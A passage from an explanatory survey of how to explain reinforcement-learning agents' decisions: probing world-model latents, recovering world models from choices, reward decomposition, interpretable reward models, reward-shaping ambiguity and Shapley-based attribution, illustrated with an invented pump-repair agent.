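If a hidden direction really stands for a variable, changing it once should alter the whole predicted future. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested this with two discs that move and collide in a simulated arena. Their world model is recurrent, which means that it updates one hidden state, here 192 numbers, at every step. The method works as follows:

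1. For 1,024 training cases, they compute the hidden state twice, once with a disc's actual velocity and once with one component of the velocity changed, and take the difference.
2. They find a few directions that account for most of these differences.
3. They fit a formula that converts a requested change of velocity into a push along those directions.
4. They apply the push once and let the model run for 12 steps without new observations. The predicted path should match the simulator's path for the changed velocity.

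Four was the smallest number of directions tested that worked. With the settings fixed, Liu and Chen repeated the test on three newly trained models. Two passed, and the third fell short on paths without collisions. Random pushes of the same size failed in all three, and pushes meant for the other disc or another moment also failed to produce the intended change. This is much stronger evidence than Zhang's, because the push had to produce one particular future and the alternative pushes failed to produce it.

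The same study shows why controls are needed. When Liu and Chen tried to shift a disc's position instead of its velocity, the intended push passed the basic test in every model, but a random push and no push at all also passed, probably because the shifts were small.

In a follow-up paper, *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) traced where the change goes. After one step, the original four directions contained only 0.8 to 13.7 per cent of it. Chen and Liu then calculated where the model's own updates would carry those four directions, and the moved directions contained 86.9 to 97.4 per cent. An engineer who watched only the original directions would wrongly conclude that the change had died out. The pattern recurred in a second type of recurrent network, although in that experiment they derived the initial push from the correct altered state.

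Both studies use a tiny world with deterministic physics and no actions to choose between. They show how to test a hidden variable properly, but they don't show that a model of a factory pump would contain one as clear-cut.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

A trained policy may have no separate world model to probe. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a sufficiently capable agent must nevertheless have learned to predict its environment, and that an engineer can recover the predictions from its choices alone. The proof assumes that:

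- the environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can see the full state and get from any state to any other;
- the agent accepts goals, including sequences of up to n sub-goals and choices between such sequences;
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

The procedure consists of either-or questions. To find the chance that a pump at 85 °C fails if left alone, the engineer offers a choice of two goals: leave such a pump running on 100 occasions and see at most k failures, or do the same and see more than k. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first move reveals its choice and nobody has to run the pumps. If the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the chance of failure is about 0.30. The error is at most

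√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability. In the example n is 201, because each of the 100 occasions takes two sub-goals (leaving the pump running, then seeing the outcome) and the first action is one more. With p = 0.30 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most about 0.05. Rare events are harder to recover, because an error that is small in absolute terms can exceed the probability itself.

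Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the third assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

Most of the assumptions are hard to meet for a real pump. A policy that learned from one fixed reward doesn't accept new goals, so the engineer can't ask it the questions. The theorem also excludes agents that care only about the immediate next state, and Richens and colleagues proved that such agents' choices need not reveal any transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the conditions, extending the result to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see the full state. In the second extension, the goals refer to the true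 state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

The biggest limitation for explanation is that the basic theorem recovers how the environment works, not what the agent expects. If a false triple made the agent overestimate the danger, the engineer would want the agent's false estimate of 0.30, not the true figure. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure can return the agent's own model if we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. They stress that, even then, the proof shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model could therefore be used to generate rollouts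 for an agent that produces none, but they would still be a reconstruction of the reasons for its decision.

### Comparing a decoded variable with a triple

The pump agent's graph contains the triple (seal, has heat limit, 80 °C), and an engineer may want to know whether the world model represents the same limit. Probing with data from one pump can't show this, because the limit never changes and a probe that always output 80 °C would be perfectly accurate. The engineer needs to train the probe on records from many pumps with different known limits and test it on pumps left out of training. If the world model's input includes the triple, the engineer should also train a probe on the input alone for comparison, because the first probe may only be recovering a value copied from the input, much as a probe can read the paddle from the pixels.

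Suppose the probe reads 120 °C. The probe may be wrong, or the triple may be wrong and the world model may have learned from sensor data that these seals survive at 85 °C. Both numbers could also be right, if the manual gives a cautious limit and the seals fail at a higher temperature.

Two perturbation tests help distinguish these cases. In the first, the engineer replaces the 80 in the triple with other believable values and checks whether the decoded limit changes to match. In the second, the engineer pushes the hidden state until the probe reads a different limit, then checks whether the predicted chance of failure changes as it should under that limit. As a control, the engineer also applies random pushes of the same size.

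| Decoded limit follows the triple | Prediction follows the decoded limit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The triple affects the prediction through this variable |
| Yes | No | The model holds the fact, but this copy doesn't drive the prediction |
| No | Yes | The model relies on a limit it learned elsewhere |
| No | No | The probe has found something that doesn't matter here |

If the model relies on a limit it learned elsewhere, correcting the triple may not change the agent's next decision, and the developer may have to retrain the world model. If the decoded limit is 120 °C, a predicted failure chance of 0.30 would be surprisingly high, since the pump is running at only 85 °C. This would suggest that something other than the decoded limit is producing the prediction, perhaps the triple influencing it by another route. None of these tests can establish the seal's true limit,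 so the technician still has to check the manual and the part itself.

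## Explaining the learned utility

Suppose the technician has checked the manual and the seal and accepts the predicted 0.30 chance of failure. The agent still had to weigh that risk against a certain repair, and it chose the repair because repairing scored −4 and waiting scored −6. These scores don't show whether the −6 stands mainly for danger to people, lost production or the price of parts.

An agent can choose well from such totals, but people need more information to understand its choice. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested an explanation that gave an average value of 9.84 if the agent went up and 9.66 if it went down. The explanation was accurate, but people could not learn from it what was wrong with the lower path.

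### Splitting the score into components

Reward decomposition keeps the parts of the score separate. In the version by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, the environment reports a separate reward for each type of outcome, such as fuel use or a crash. The agent learns to estimate the future reward of each type, and the estimates add up to the ordinary value of an action:

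Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred action a to action b, we subtract one from the other for each component:

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

A positive difference is a reason for a, and a negative one is a reason for b. For the invented pump, a breakdown causes losses of 8 for production, 4 for parts and 8 for safety, and waiting leads to a breakdown with a probability of 0.30.

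| Component | Repair | Wait | Repair minus wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | −3 | −2.4 | −0.6 |
| Parts | −1 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Safety | 0 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| Total | −4 | −6 | +2.0 |

The agent ordered the repair because of safety, even though the repair is slightly worse for production. A technician might have assumed that the agent ordered it to protect production.

Three components are easy to read, but some agents have many more. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward combined over ten types. For such cases they propose the minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The calculation has four steps:

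1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages. For the repair, the only one is production, so the sum is 0.6.
2. Collect advantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds that figure. Safety alone gives 2.4, so the set contains only safety.
3. Remove the smallest advantage from the set and add up the rest. Here nothing is left, so the sum is 0.
4. Collect disadvantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds the figure from step 3. Here that means production. These disadvantages show why the agent needed every advantage in the set.

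The technician would then read that the agent ordered the repair because the gain in safety outweighs the lost production. The explanation would leave out the small saving on parts.

Safety is also necessary for this decision, since without it the total would be −0.4 and the agent would wait. The components in a minimal sufficient explanation aren't always necessary. Suppose the factory adds a component for environmental damage, and the repair has an advantage of 2.4 there too, because a failed seal would leak oil. Either advantage is now enough to outweigh the lost production, so the explanation includes only one. Juozapaitis and colleagues break exact ties by a fixed ordering of the components, so the technician could read about the environment but not about safety. This is the same redundancy problem as with the manual and the service bulletin. An engineer can avoid it by showing the full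 table whenever it is short enough to read.

### Training components that match the agent's behaviour

The pump's table is simple arithmetic because its utility model scores each outcome by component. An agent that looks far ahead has to learn the components, and an obvious way of training them gives misleading results. HRA, an earlier method designed to speed up learning, updates each component towards

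rᵢ + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Each component therefore assumes that the agent will spend the rest of its time pursuing that one type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use

rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a⁺)

where a⁺ is the next action with the highest total. Each component then estimates what the agent will earn by doing what it actually does. They proved that these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, although the errors of a simple network fell almost to zero in a small grid world.

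The grid world also shows how HRA can fail. From the square directly below a treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the component for gold predicted that the agent could still collect some gold first. The component for treasure predicted that it would get the treasure as well. The agent could have carried out either plan, but it kept hitting the wall instead.

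Separate components can also help developers find faults that a total would hide. In a spacecraft-landing game, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that their agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Near the ground, rewards for flying slowly and getting closer to the landing pad mattered far more than the penalty for crashing. They also found that HRA predicted large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. They traced these predictions to the training algorithm, which made small positive errors early on and amplified them in later updates.

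### What people learn from reward bars

A bar chart is the usual way to show people the components. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested these charts, called reward bars, on 124 people without training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at 14 points, tried to predict which of four areas it would attack. After each prediction they saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation, one got reward bars, one got saliency maps, and one got both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

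Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reward bars alone. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

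More explanation didn't always help people predict the agent's next action. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with no explanation was the most accurate. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, adds that the combined explanation demanded disproportionate mental effort.

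Eight participants spotted a fault in the agent, and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent expected heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it attacked an enemy, although after training it hit friendly units only when it had no alternative. Its training method had learned the value of the agent's behaviour during training, which included random attacks on friendly units. These attacks stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same. The bars were a faithful explanation because the agent compared these numbers when it chose an action, but the numbers overestimated the penalties it would receive after training.

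Later studies have been more favourable to reward bars, at least for showing an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people which of two rewards an agent valued more, for example driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Reward bars significantly improved the answers of 127 people who judged driving agents and 159 who judged Pac-Man agents. The task suited the bars because, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, they come close to displaying the answer. The agents were also trained with HRA, so the bars may have shown their future rewards inaccurately. Participants with bars did better than those who saw videos, but were no more confident or satisfied.

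Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested an explanation closer to an undivided score. It showed 100 people how much reward a Pac-Man agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, but not what the reward was for. People picked the agent's goal from four options and were right 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Their accuracy was 50.5 per cent when the agent's goal was to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards, and close to chance for the other goals. With videos of what the agent had done in similar situations, people were right 53.0 per cent of the time overall. People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy, so a developer can't test this kind of explanation just by asking users how well they understand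 it.

### Influence predictors

Developers may not want to rebuild an agent's utility in components. Alabdulkarim and colleagues leave the agent as it is and train extra networks beside it, called influence predictors, with one for each source of reward. The predictors learn from the agent's own experience, but each counts only the rewards from its own source and treats all others as zero. In the basic version, each predictor U learns towards

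|rᵢ| + γ · max Uᵢ(s′, a′)

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so the predictor measures how strongly a source affects a situation, whether the effect is good or bad. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the system simulates both paths and finds the predictors that differ most between them. It then fills in a sentence, such as one saying that one path passes dangerous blue obstacles and the other feels safer. This requires a simulator or a world model.

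In a study with 81 people, participants predicted twice whether an agent would go up or down, having seen explanations of its earlier choices.

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Influence predictors | 85.7% |
| Average value of each path | 66.7% |
| Map of the values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between influence predictors and no explanation was statistically significant. The sentences also named the dangerous objects, which the numbers and the map did not, so some of the benefit may have come from the naming.

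To check faithfulness, Alabdulkarim and colleagues added up the positive predictors, subtracted the negative ones and compared the highest-scoring action with the one the agent chose. The two matched 72 per cent of the time. The predictors' formula probably causes some of the mismatches, because it has the same flaw as HRA. It takes the maximum, so each predictor is calculated as if the agent will head for that predictor's source of reward, even if the source is a danger. A safety predictor for the pump would be calculated as if the agent will keep waiting until the pump breaks, so it could give a high risk today for a pump that the agent would repair next week.

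A second test used the game Crafter, with 15 predictors and a training method that follows the agent's own behaviour more closely. The combined predictions differed from the agent's values by about 3 per cent, a much better match. But this comparison checks only the sum, so if one predictor is too high and another too low, the total can still be right while the explanation is wrong about both.

When developers can change the agent, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) offers a more direct method. It builds value components into actor-critic agents, which train a policy together with a critic. DreamerV3 is an actor-critic agent, so in principle its critic could output separate values for production, parts and safety.

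### Looking inside a learned reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer the way the factory can list its costs. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. The reward model is usually an LLM that outputs a single number, which serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. This score has no named components, so researchers have to build them in or look for them afterwards.

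ArmoRM is a reward model with built-in components. It scores answers on 19 separate objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. This resembles reward decomposition, but it requires people to rate answers on the separate objectives, which is expensive, and each of the 19 scores is still unexplained.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the extra ratings. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Their reward model, SARM, places one of these in the middle of an LLM and computes the score directly from it:

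score = z₁·w₁ + z₂·w₂ + …

Here z is how active a feature is and w is its learned weight. The largest version has about 65,000 features, but at most 192 contribute to any one score. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, this version scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model built on an LLM of the same size, so readable features needn't make a reward model worse. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of equal size lowered the score to 68.4.

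The labels are less reliable than the sum. GPT-4o, an LLM, reads passages that activate each feature and then writes its label. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but it is activated by the passage "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which suggests that the model may partly reward polite closing phrases. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, which raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous questions and left other scores almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the feature is active mainly on such answers, but it doesn't confirm the label, because a feature that detected the typical wording of a refusal would pass the same test. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar design with a smaller scoring network.

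An exact sum can also mislead if its terms affect one another. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two reward models into contributions from each of 64 internal parts. He then swapped one part's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and measured the change in the score. The size of a part's contribution did not predict the effect of replacing it, and the average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the last layers contributed most to the score, but replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing part of the first layer changed the score by 30 units.

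These figures come from only three pairs of answers per model. The large effect of the first layer also explains little, since everything later in the network depends on it. But the result shows why an exact breakdown of the pump's score is more useful than an exact breakdown of a network's. Removing the pump's safety component changes the total by exactly 2.4 because nothing else depends on it, whereas removing one layer of a network changes what all the later layers compute.

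A third approach gives reasons in words and tests them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains an LLM to suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another, for instance because it breaks a task into ordered steps. Another LLM then adds this behaviour to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. The reason passes if the losing answer's score rises and the winning answer's score falls. Before it was trained on the results of these tests, the explainer did about as well as GPT-4o or worse.

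| Source of the reasons | Share that passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer after training | 38–48% |

If the edits had moved the scores up or down at random, about 25 per cent would have passed, so even the trained explainer is far from reliable. Some reasons may have failed because the edit changed something else in the answer. Yet the same reasons were enough to predict the reward model's preferred answer in 82 to 92 per cent of cases, so a reason can fit the outcome well without being faithful.

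The method found some biases worth correcting. One reward model gave higher scores to answers with padding, polished wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty that added nothing. Extra training against these biases raised the model's score on a test of resistance to such tricks from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations account for only 2.5 points of the gain.

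### Different rewards for the same behaviour

A developer might hope to work out an agent's utility by watching what it does. This can't give a unique answer, because different rewards can lead to identical behaviour. The standard demonstration is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It starts with any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

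r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole future, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), and the later terms cancel in the same way. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on the current state but not on the action, so it shifts every action's value by the same amount and doesn't change which action is best.

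For the pump, let Φ be 5 when the seal is new and 0 when it is worn. The calculation ends at the inspection, where Φ is 0 in either case. There is no discount, so γ is 1.

| Action and reward | Now | Later, up to the inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, original reward | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Repair, changed reward | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Wait, original reward | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Wait, changed reward | 0 | −6 | −6 |

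With the original reward, the explanation for the repair would be that the agent accepts a loss now to avoid a larger expected loss later. With the changed reward, it could be that fitting a new seal brings an immediate reward. The two agents would make the same choice in every situation, so an engineer could never tell by observation which explanation is right.

The potential affects a chart of immediate rewards and a rollout that stops early without a critic's estimate. It doesn't affect the difference between two actions' rewards over the whole future, because −Φ(s₀) appears in both totals and cancels. In the spacecraft game, shaping rewards dominated these differences, so either those rewards didn't have the form required for the cancellation or the agent had misjudged their long-term value.

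Reward models have a similar ambiguity. Their training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt wouldn't change how well the model fits the data. A score of 7 therefore means little by itself, and an answer that scores 7 isn't necessarily better than one that scores 5 on a different prompt.

### Whose categories, and whose values

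Even when the total is fixed, designers decide how to divide it. Suppose half of the pump's safety cost stands for fire damage to the building, and another designer counts this damage as lost production. A breakdown now costs 12 for production, 4 for parts and 4 for safety, which is still 20 in total. The agent behaves as before, but the explanation now attributes more of the cost to production and less to safety.

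| Component | Repair minus wait, first designer | Repair minus wait, second designer |
|---|---|---|
| Production | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Parts | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Safety | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| Total | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The first designer's table shows the agent giving up some production for safety, while the second's shows the repair as better in every respect, with no trade-off. Both tables are faithful, so a user needs to know what each component includes.

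The agent could instead learn the categories. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for reward components that an agent can pursue one at a time without obtaining the others. This could work in a game where the player collects different objects in different places. It seems a poor fit for the pump, where a single breakdown causes all three kinds of cost. Someone would still have to name the components the method found.

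A more serious limitation is that an accurate account of the score can't show that the score reflects what people wanted. Suppose the pump stands in a locked room where a breakdown would hardly endanger anyone. The factory meant the safety cost to be 0.8, but an engineer left out the decimal point in the reward used to train the utility model. The explanation correctly gives the model's safety advantage as 2.4. With the intended cost, the advantage would be only 0.24, the total would be −0.16, and the agent would wait, as the factory wanted.

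Mistakes of this kind are harder to find in a reward model, because no one entered the weights by hand. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found that the models favour the style of particular LLMs and are sensitive to the order of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) attributes biases to the LLM from which the reward model was built, so some of the model's values may not come from the people who compared the answers.

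The remedy is to compare the learned utility with a judgement that doesn't depend on it. The components help because they turn the weights into questions that people can answer. In the pump's utility model, the danger from one breakdown counts as much as the full cost of two repairs. A factory manager doesn't need to understand reinforcement learning to say that this gives danger far too much weight for a pump in a locked room.

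## Tracing one decision through all the parts

A manager who thinks the utility model gives danger too much weight may ask whether that weight was the reason for the February repair. Without the safety cost, the margin for repairing over waiting falls from 2 to −0.4, so the agent would have waited. It would also have waited without the heat-limit triple, which lowers the margin to −3 when removed alone. Both findings are correct, but the two effects overlap. Separately, the removals lower the margin by 2.4 and 5, a total of 7.4, while removing both lowers it by only 5.4. An account of the whole decision has to deal with this overlap and should include only parts that were running when the agent chose.

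### Which parts were running

DreamerV3's trained policy picks each action without a rollout, but it still depends on the world model. Its input is a latent state, and two components of the world model compute that state at every step. The description by Hafner and colleagues shows which components run when the agent acts:

| Component | What it does | Runs when the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Compresses the current observation | Yes |
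| Sequence model | Carries information forward from earlier steps | Yes |
| Policy | Chooses the action | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | Predicts a latent state without an observation | No |
| Reward predictor | Scores an imagined state | No |
| Critic | Estimates the reward after the rollout ends | No |

After training, an engineer could delete the dynamics predictor, reward predictor and critic, and the agent would still choose the same actions. A rollout shown to a user afterwards is therefore a reconstruction. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* acknowledges that its world model exists mainly to make training efficient.

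The same limit would apply to a pump agent with a trained policy that took in the sensor readings and the heat-limit triple. A developer could still test the triple's influence by replacing it and running the agent again, because the triple is an input. Changing the predicted chance of failure from 0.30 to 0.05 would have no effect, because the policy never receives that number. Setting the safety cost to zero would also have no effect, even if that cost was the main reason training produced a policy that repairs hot pumps. To measure the cost's influence, the developer would have to retrain the policy without it. Random differences between training runs can also change individual decisions, so the developer would need several runs with the cost and several without. The developer would then learn how the cost shapes the policy in general, but less about the repair in February.

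A reconstruction can still be useful if the engineer compares it with the policy in more than one situation. Suppose the rollouts imply that repairing is better than waiting only when the pump is hotter than 82 °C. If the policy also switches between waiting and repairing near 82 °C, it has probably learned roughly the same trade-off. If the policy still orders a repair at 60 °C, the rollouts are the wrong explanation for its repair at 85 °C, even though they favor the same action.

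### How the triple and the safety cost combine

The invented pump agent plans at decision time, so all three parts run and an engineer can change any of them and recompute the choice. A repair costs 4. A breakdown costs 20 with the safety cost and 12 without it, and the world model puts the chance of a breakdown at 0.30 with the triple and 0.05 without it. The margin is the expected cost of waiting minus the cost of the repair:

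| | With the safety cost | Without the safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| With the triple | 0.30 × 20 − 4 = +2.0 | 0.30 × 12 − 4 = −0.4 |
| Without the triple | 0.05 × 20 − 4 = −3.0 | 0.05 × 12 − 4 = −3.4 |

The agent orders the repair only if it has both the triple and the safety cost. The triple raises the chance of a breakdown by 0.25, and the safety cost makes a breakdown 8 units worse, so 0.25 × 8 = 2 units of the margin exist only when both are present. Removing either one loses these 2 units, so testing the two separately counts the units twice, which explains the difference between 7.4 and 5.4.

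Shapley values, which can divide credit between redundant facts, also work for parts of different kinds. With two parts, there are only two orders to average:

| Order | Change from the triple | Change from the safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triple first | −3.4 to −0.4, or 3.0 | −0.4 to +2.0, or 2.4 |
| Safety cost first | −3.0 to +2.0, or 5.0 | −3.4 to −3.0, or 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.0 | 1.4 |

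The two values add up to 5.4, as they should. Each value is what that part contributes alone (3.0 for the triple and 0.4 for the safety cost) plus half of the 2 units that depend on both parts.

The agent would have waited if either the triple or the safety cost had been missing, so both were fully necessary, and it would be wrong to conclude that the triple was nearly three times as necessary as the safety cost. Shapley values help a developer compare many parts, but the manager asked whether the safety cost changed the decision, which the table of margins already shows. The technician needs no numbers. A fair explanation would be that the seal was running above its heat limit and a breakdown could injure someone, and that the agent would have waited if either had not been true.

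The values also depend on what replaces a missing part. If the world model defaulted to a more cautious 0.15 without the triple, the agent would still wait, but the triple's value would drop from 4.0 to 2.4 and the safety cost's would rise from 1.4 to 1.8. A substitute is hardest to choose for the world model itself, because the agent can't compare actions without some prediction. An engineer might use the average failure rate of similar pumps, and would have to report that choice with the result.

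Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, found this dependence in LLM agents. They divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and replaced a weak LLM with a stronger one in all 16 combinations of modules. When they repeated the test with a different LLM as the starting point, the Shapley values changed. The share of pairs of tested LLMs that kept the same order was 91.67 per cent for the reasoning module but only 58.33 per cent for the reflection module. A random order would give about 50 per cent.

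### What the tests cost

The pump calculation needs only four combinations because it has two parts to remove. If the agent instead retrieved 50 facts and the world model ran 20 rollouts of 10 steps for each action, removing one fact at a time would take 50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 model steps per action. Removing each of the 1,225 pairs of facts would take 245,000 steps. Exact Shapley values would require evaluating every subset of the 50 facts, and there are more than a thousand trillion subsets.

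Even 20 rollouts may not be enough. If each rollout ends in a breakdown with a probability of 0.30, the estimate from 20 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.10. A breakdown lowers the score by 20 units, so the score for waiting is uncertain by about 2 units, as large as the whole margin. The 5-unit effect of the heat limit would probably still be detectable, but the 0.6-unit effect of the pump's age would not. Reducing the uncertainty to half a unit takes about 340 rollouts, or 17 times the computation. A world model that outputs the probability of a breakdown directly avoids this problem.

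Agents that choose among many possible plans take more computation to test. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies robot planners that generate 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, so a single plan requires 9,000 evaluations. Removing a fact could change the plan, so an engineer would have to repeat the whole search for each of the 50 facts.

The engineer can avoid some of this work. If the agent saved its rollouts, the engineer can test a different safety cost by rescoring the same predicted futures, and other changes to the utility model need no new rollouts either. To test the facts, the engineer can remove half of them at once and continue only with a half that affects the margin. If one fact out of 50 is responsible, testing both halves each time finds it in at most 12 runs, or 2,400 model steps per action. This fails when the manual's heat limit is in one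 half and the bulletin's is in the other, so facts about the same property should stay together.

Another option is to test every fact on its own, then test pairs only among the ten facts with the largest effects. This takes 19,000 model steps per action, compared with 255,000 for testing every fact and every pair. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides some support for starting with single effects. Liu ran an LLM agent with all 32 combinations of five components, including tools, memory and an instruction to plan. Adding up one fixed effect per component explained 91.6 per cent of the variation in average scores. A formula that also included effects for pairs of components was worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit.

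This shortcut can miss interactions between components. In 18 of the 20 cases where a component's effect depended most strongly on the others, Liu found that the effect switched between harmful and helpful. Averages over 100 questions may also conceal interactions that matter in a single decision. In the pump example, 2 of the 5.4 units come from an interaction.

*Events, Not Pixels* (2026) suggests a way to shorten the rollouts. In three families of world models tested on 26 Atari games, errors in the predicted total reward were concentrated at the steps where the agent earned a reward or the game ended. For the pump, the equivalent step is the breakdown, so an engineer could first check whether removing a fact changes the predicted chance of a breakdown, and run full rollouts only for the facts whose removal changes it. It is unknown whether the pattern holds outside games.

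### Experiments that trace a failure to one part

A developer often starts with a bad outcome and wants to know which part to fix. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, developed a method called CanTest for agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. It looks for errors in perception, memory, planning and the final choice of action:

1. An expert model with access to the full map, together with an image-labelling model, supplies the correct output for each part.
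2. CanTest compares these with the agent's actual outputs and lists the errors.
3. It replaces one wrong output with the correct one and lets the agent continue from there.
4. If the agent now succeeds, that error was a cause of the failure. If several corrections would each have led to success, CanTest blames the earliest error.

Correcting the part identified as faulty repaired between 81.30 and 96.69 per cent of failures, depending on the agent and the part. This is good evidence that the corrections work, but choosing the earliest error is only a convention. Suppose the triple for the pump's heat limit is wrong because the true limit is 180 °C, and someone also entered the safety cost as 8 instead of 0.8. Correcting either mistake would prevent the needless repair. Under CanTest's rule, the triple would count as the fault because the agent reads it before scoring any action, and the wrong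 safety cost could stay in place. A developer should see every correction that would have changed the outcome.

The method also needs a correct output for every part. A simulator with a map can provide these outputs for navigation, but nobody knows the correct probability that a particular pump will fail on a particular day.

Jia and colleagues use less information to diagnose planners that have a world model. They take a task with a known solution and score that solution with the planner's own scoring rule. If the known solution scores higher than everything the planner tried, the planner didn't search widely enough. Otherwise, the planner's scores were wrong. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, 17 of one planner's 20 failures were search failures. On robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the failures came from wrong scores.

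For the robot arm, the wrong scores came from the world model's predictions, not the scoring rule. The rule rates outcomes higher the more they look like a picture of the goal. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it separated successes from failures at 0.94 when it rated real outcomes, but only 0.54 when it rated the world model's predictions. The arm also solved more tasks without the world model. Of 168 new tasks, it solved 127 by averaging the actions from similar human or scripted demonstrations, and at most 87 when the world model chose among the demonstrations.

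Researchers disagree about which part of an agent a failure should be attributed to. Suppose a planner finds a bad plan that the world model overrates. Jia and colleagues count this as a scoring failure. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts it as a search error if another planner could have avoided the plan with the same world model and amount of computation. Neither definition is wrong, but the statement "the world model failed" is unclear unless it's tied to one of them. Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee success. In *IMWM* (2026), planners with correct dynamics failed on two tasks because they didn't find good plans.

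Correcting a smaller prediction error can improve an agent's choices more than correcting a larger one. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that all candidate actions share from errors in the differences between actions. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of world model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences led to better choices than correcting only the shared error. Two of the six involved DreamerV3's world model. For the pump, an agent whose world model predicts every temperature 3 degrees too high might still choose well, while a smaller error about how waiting affects the seal could change its choice.

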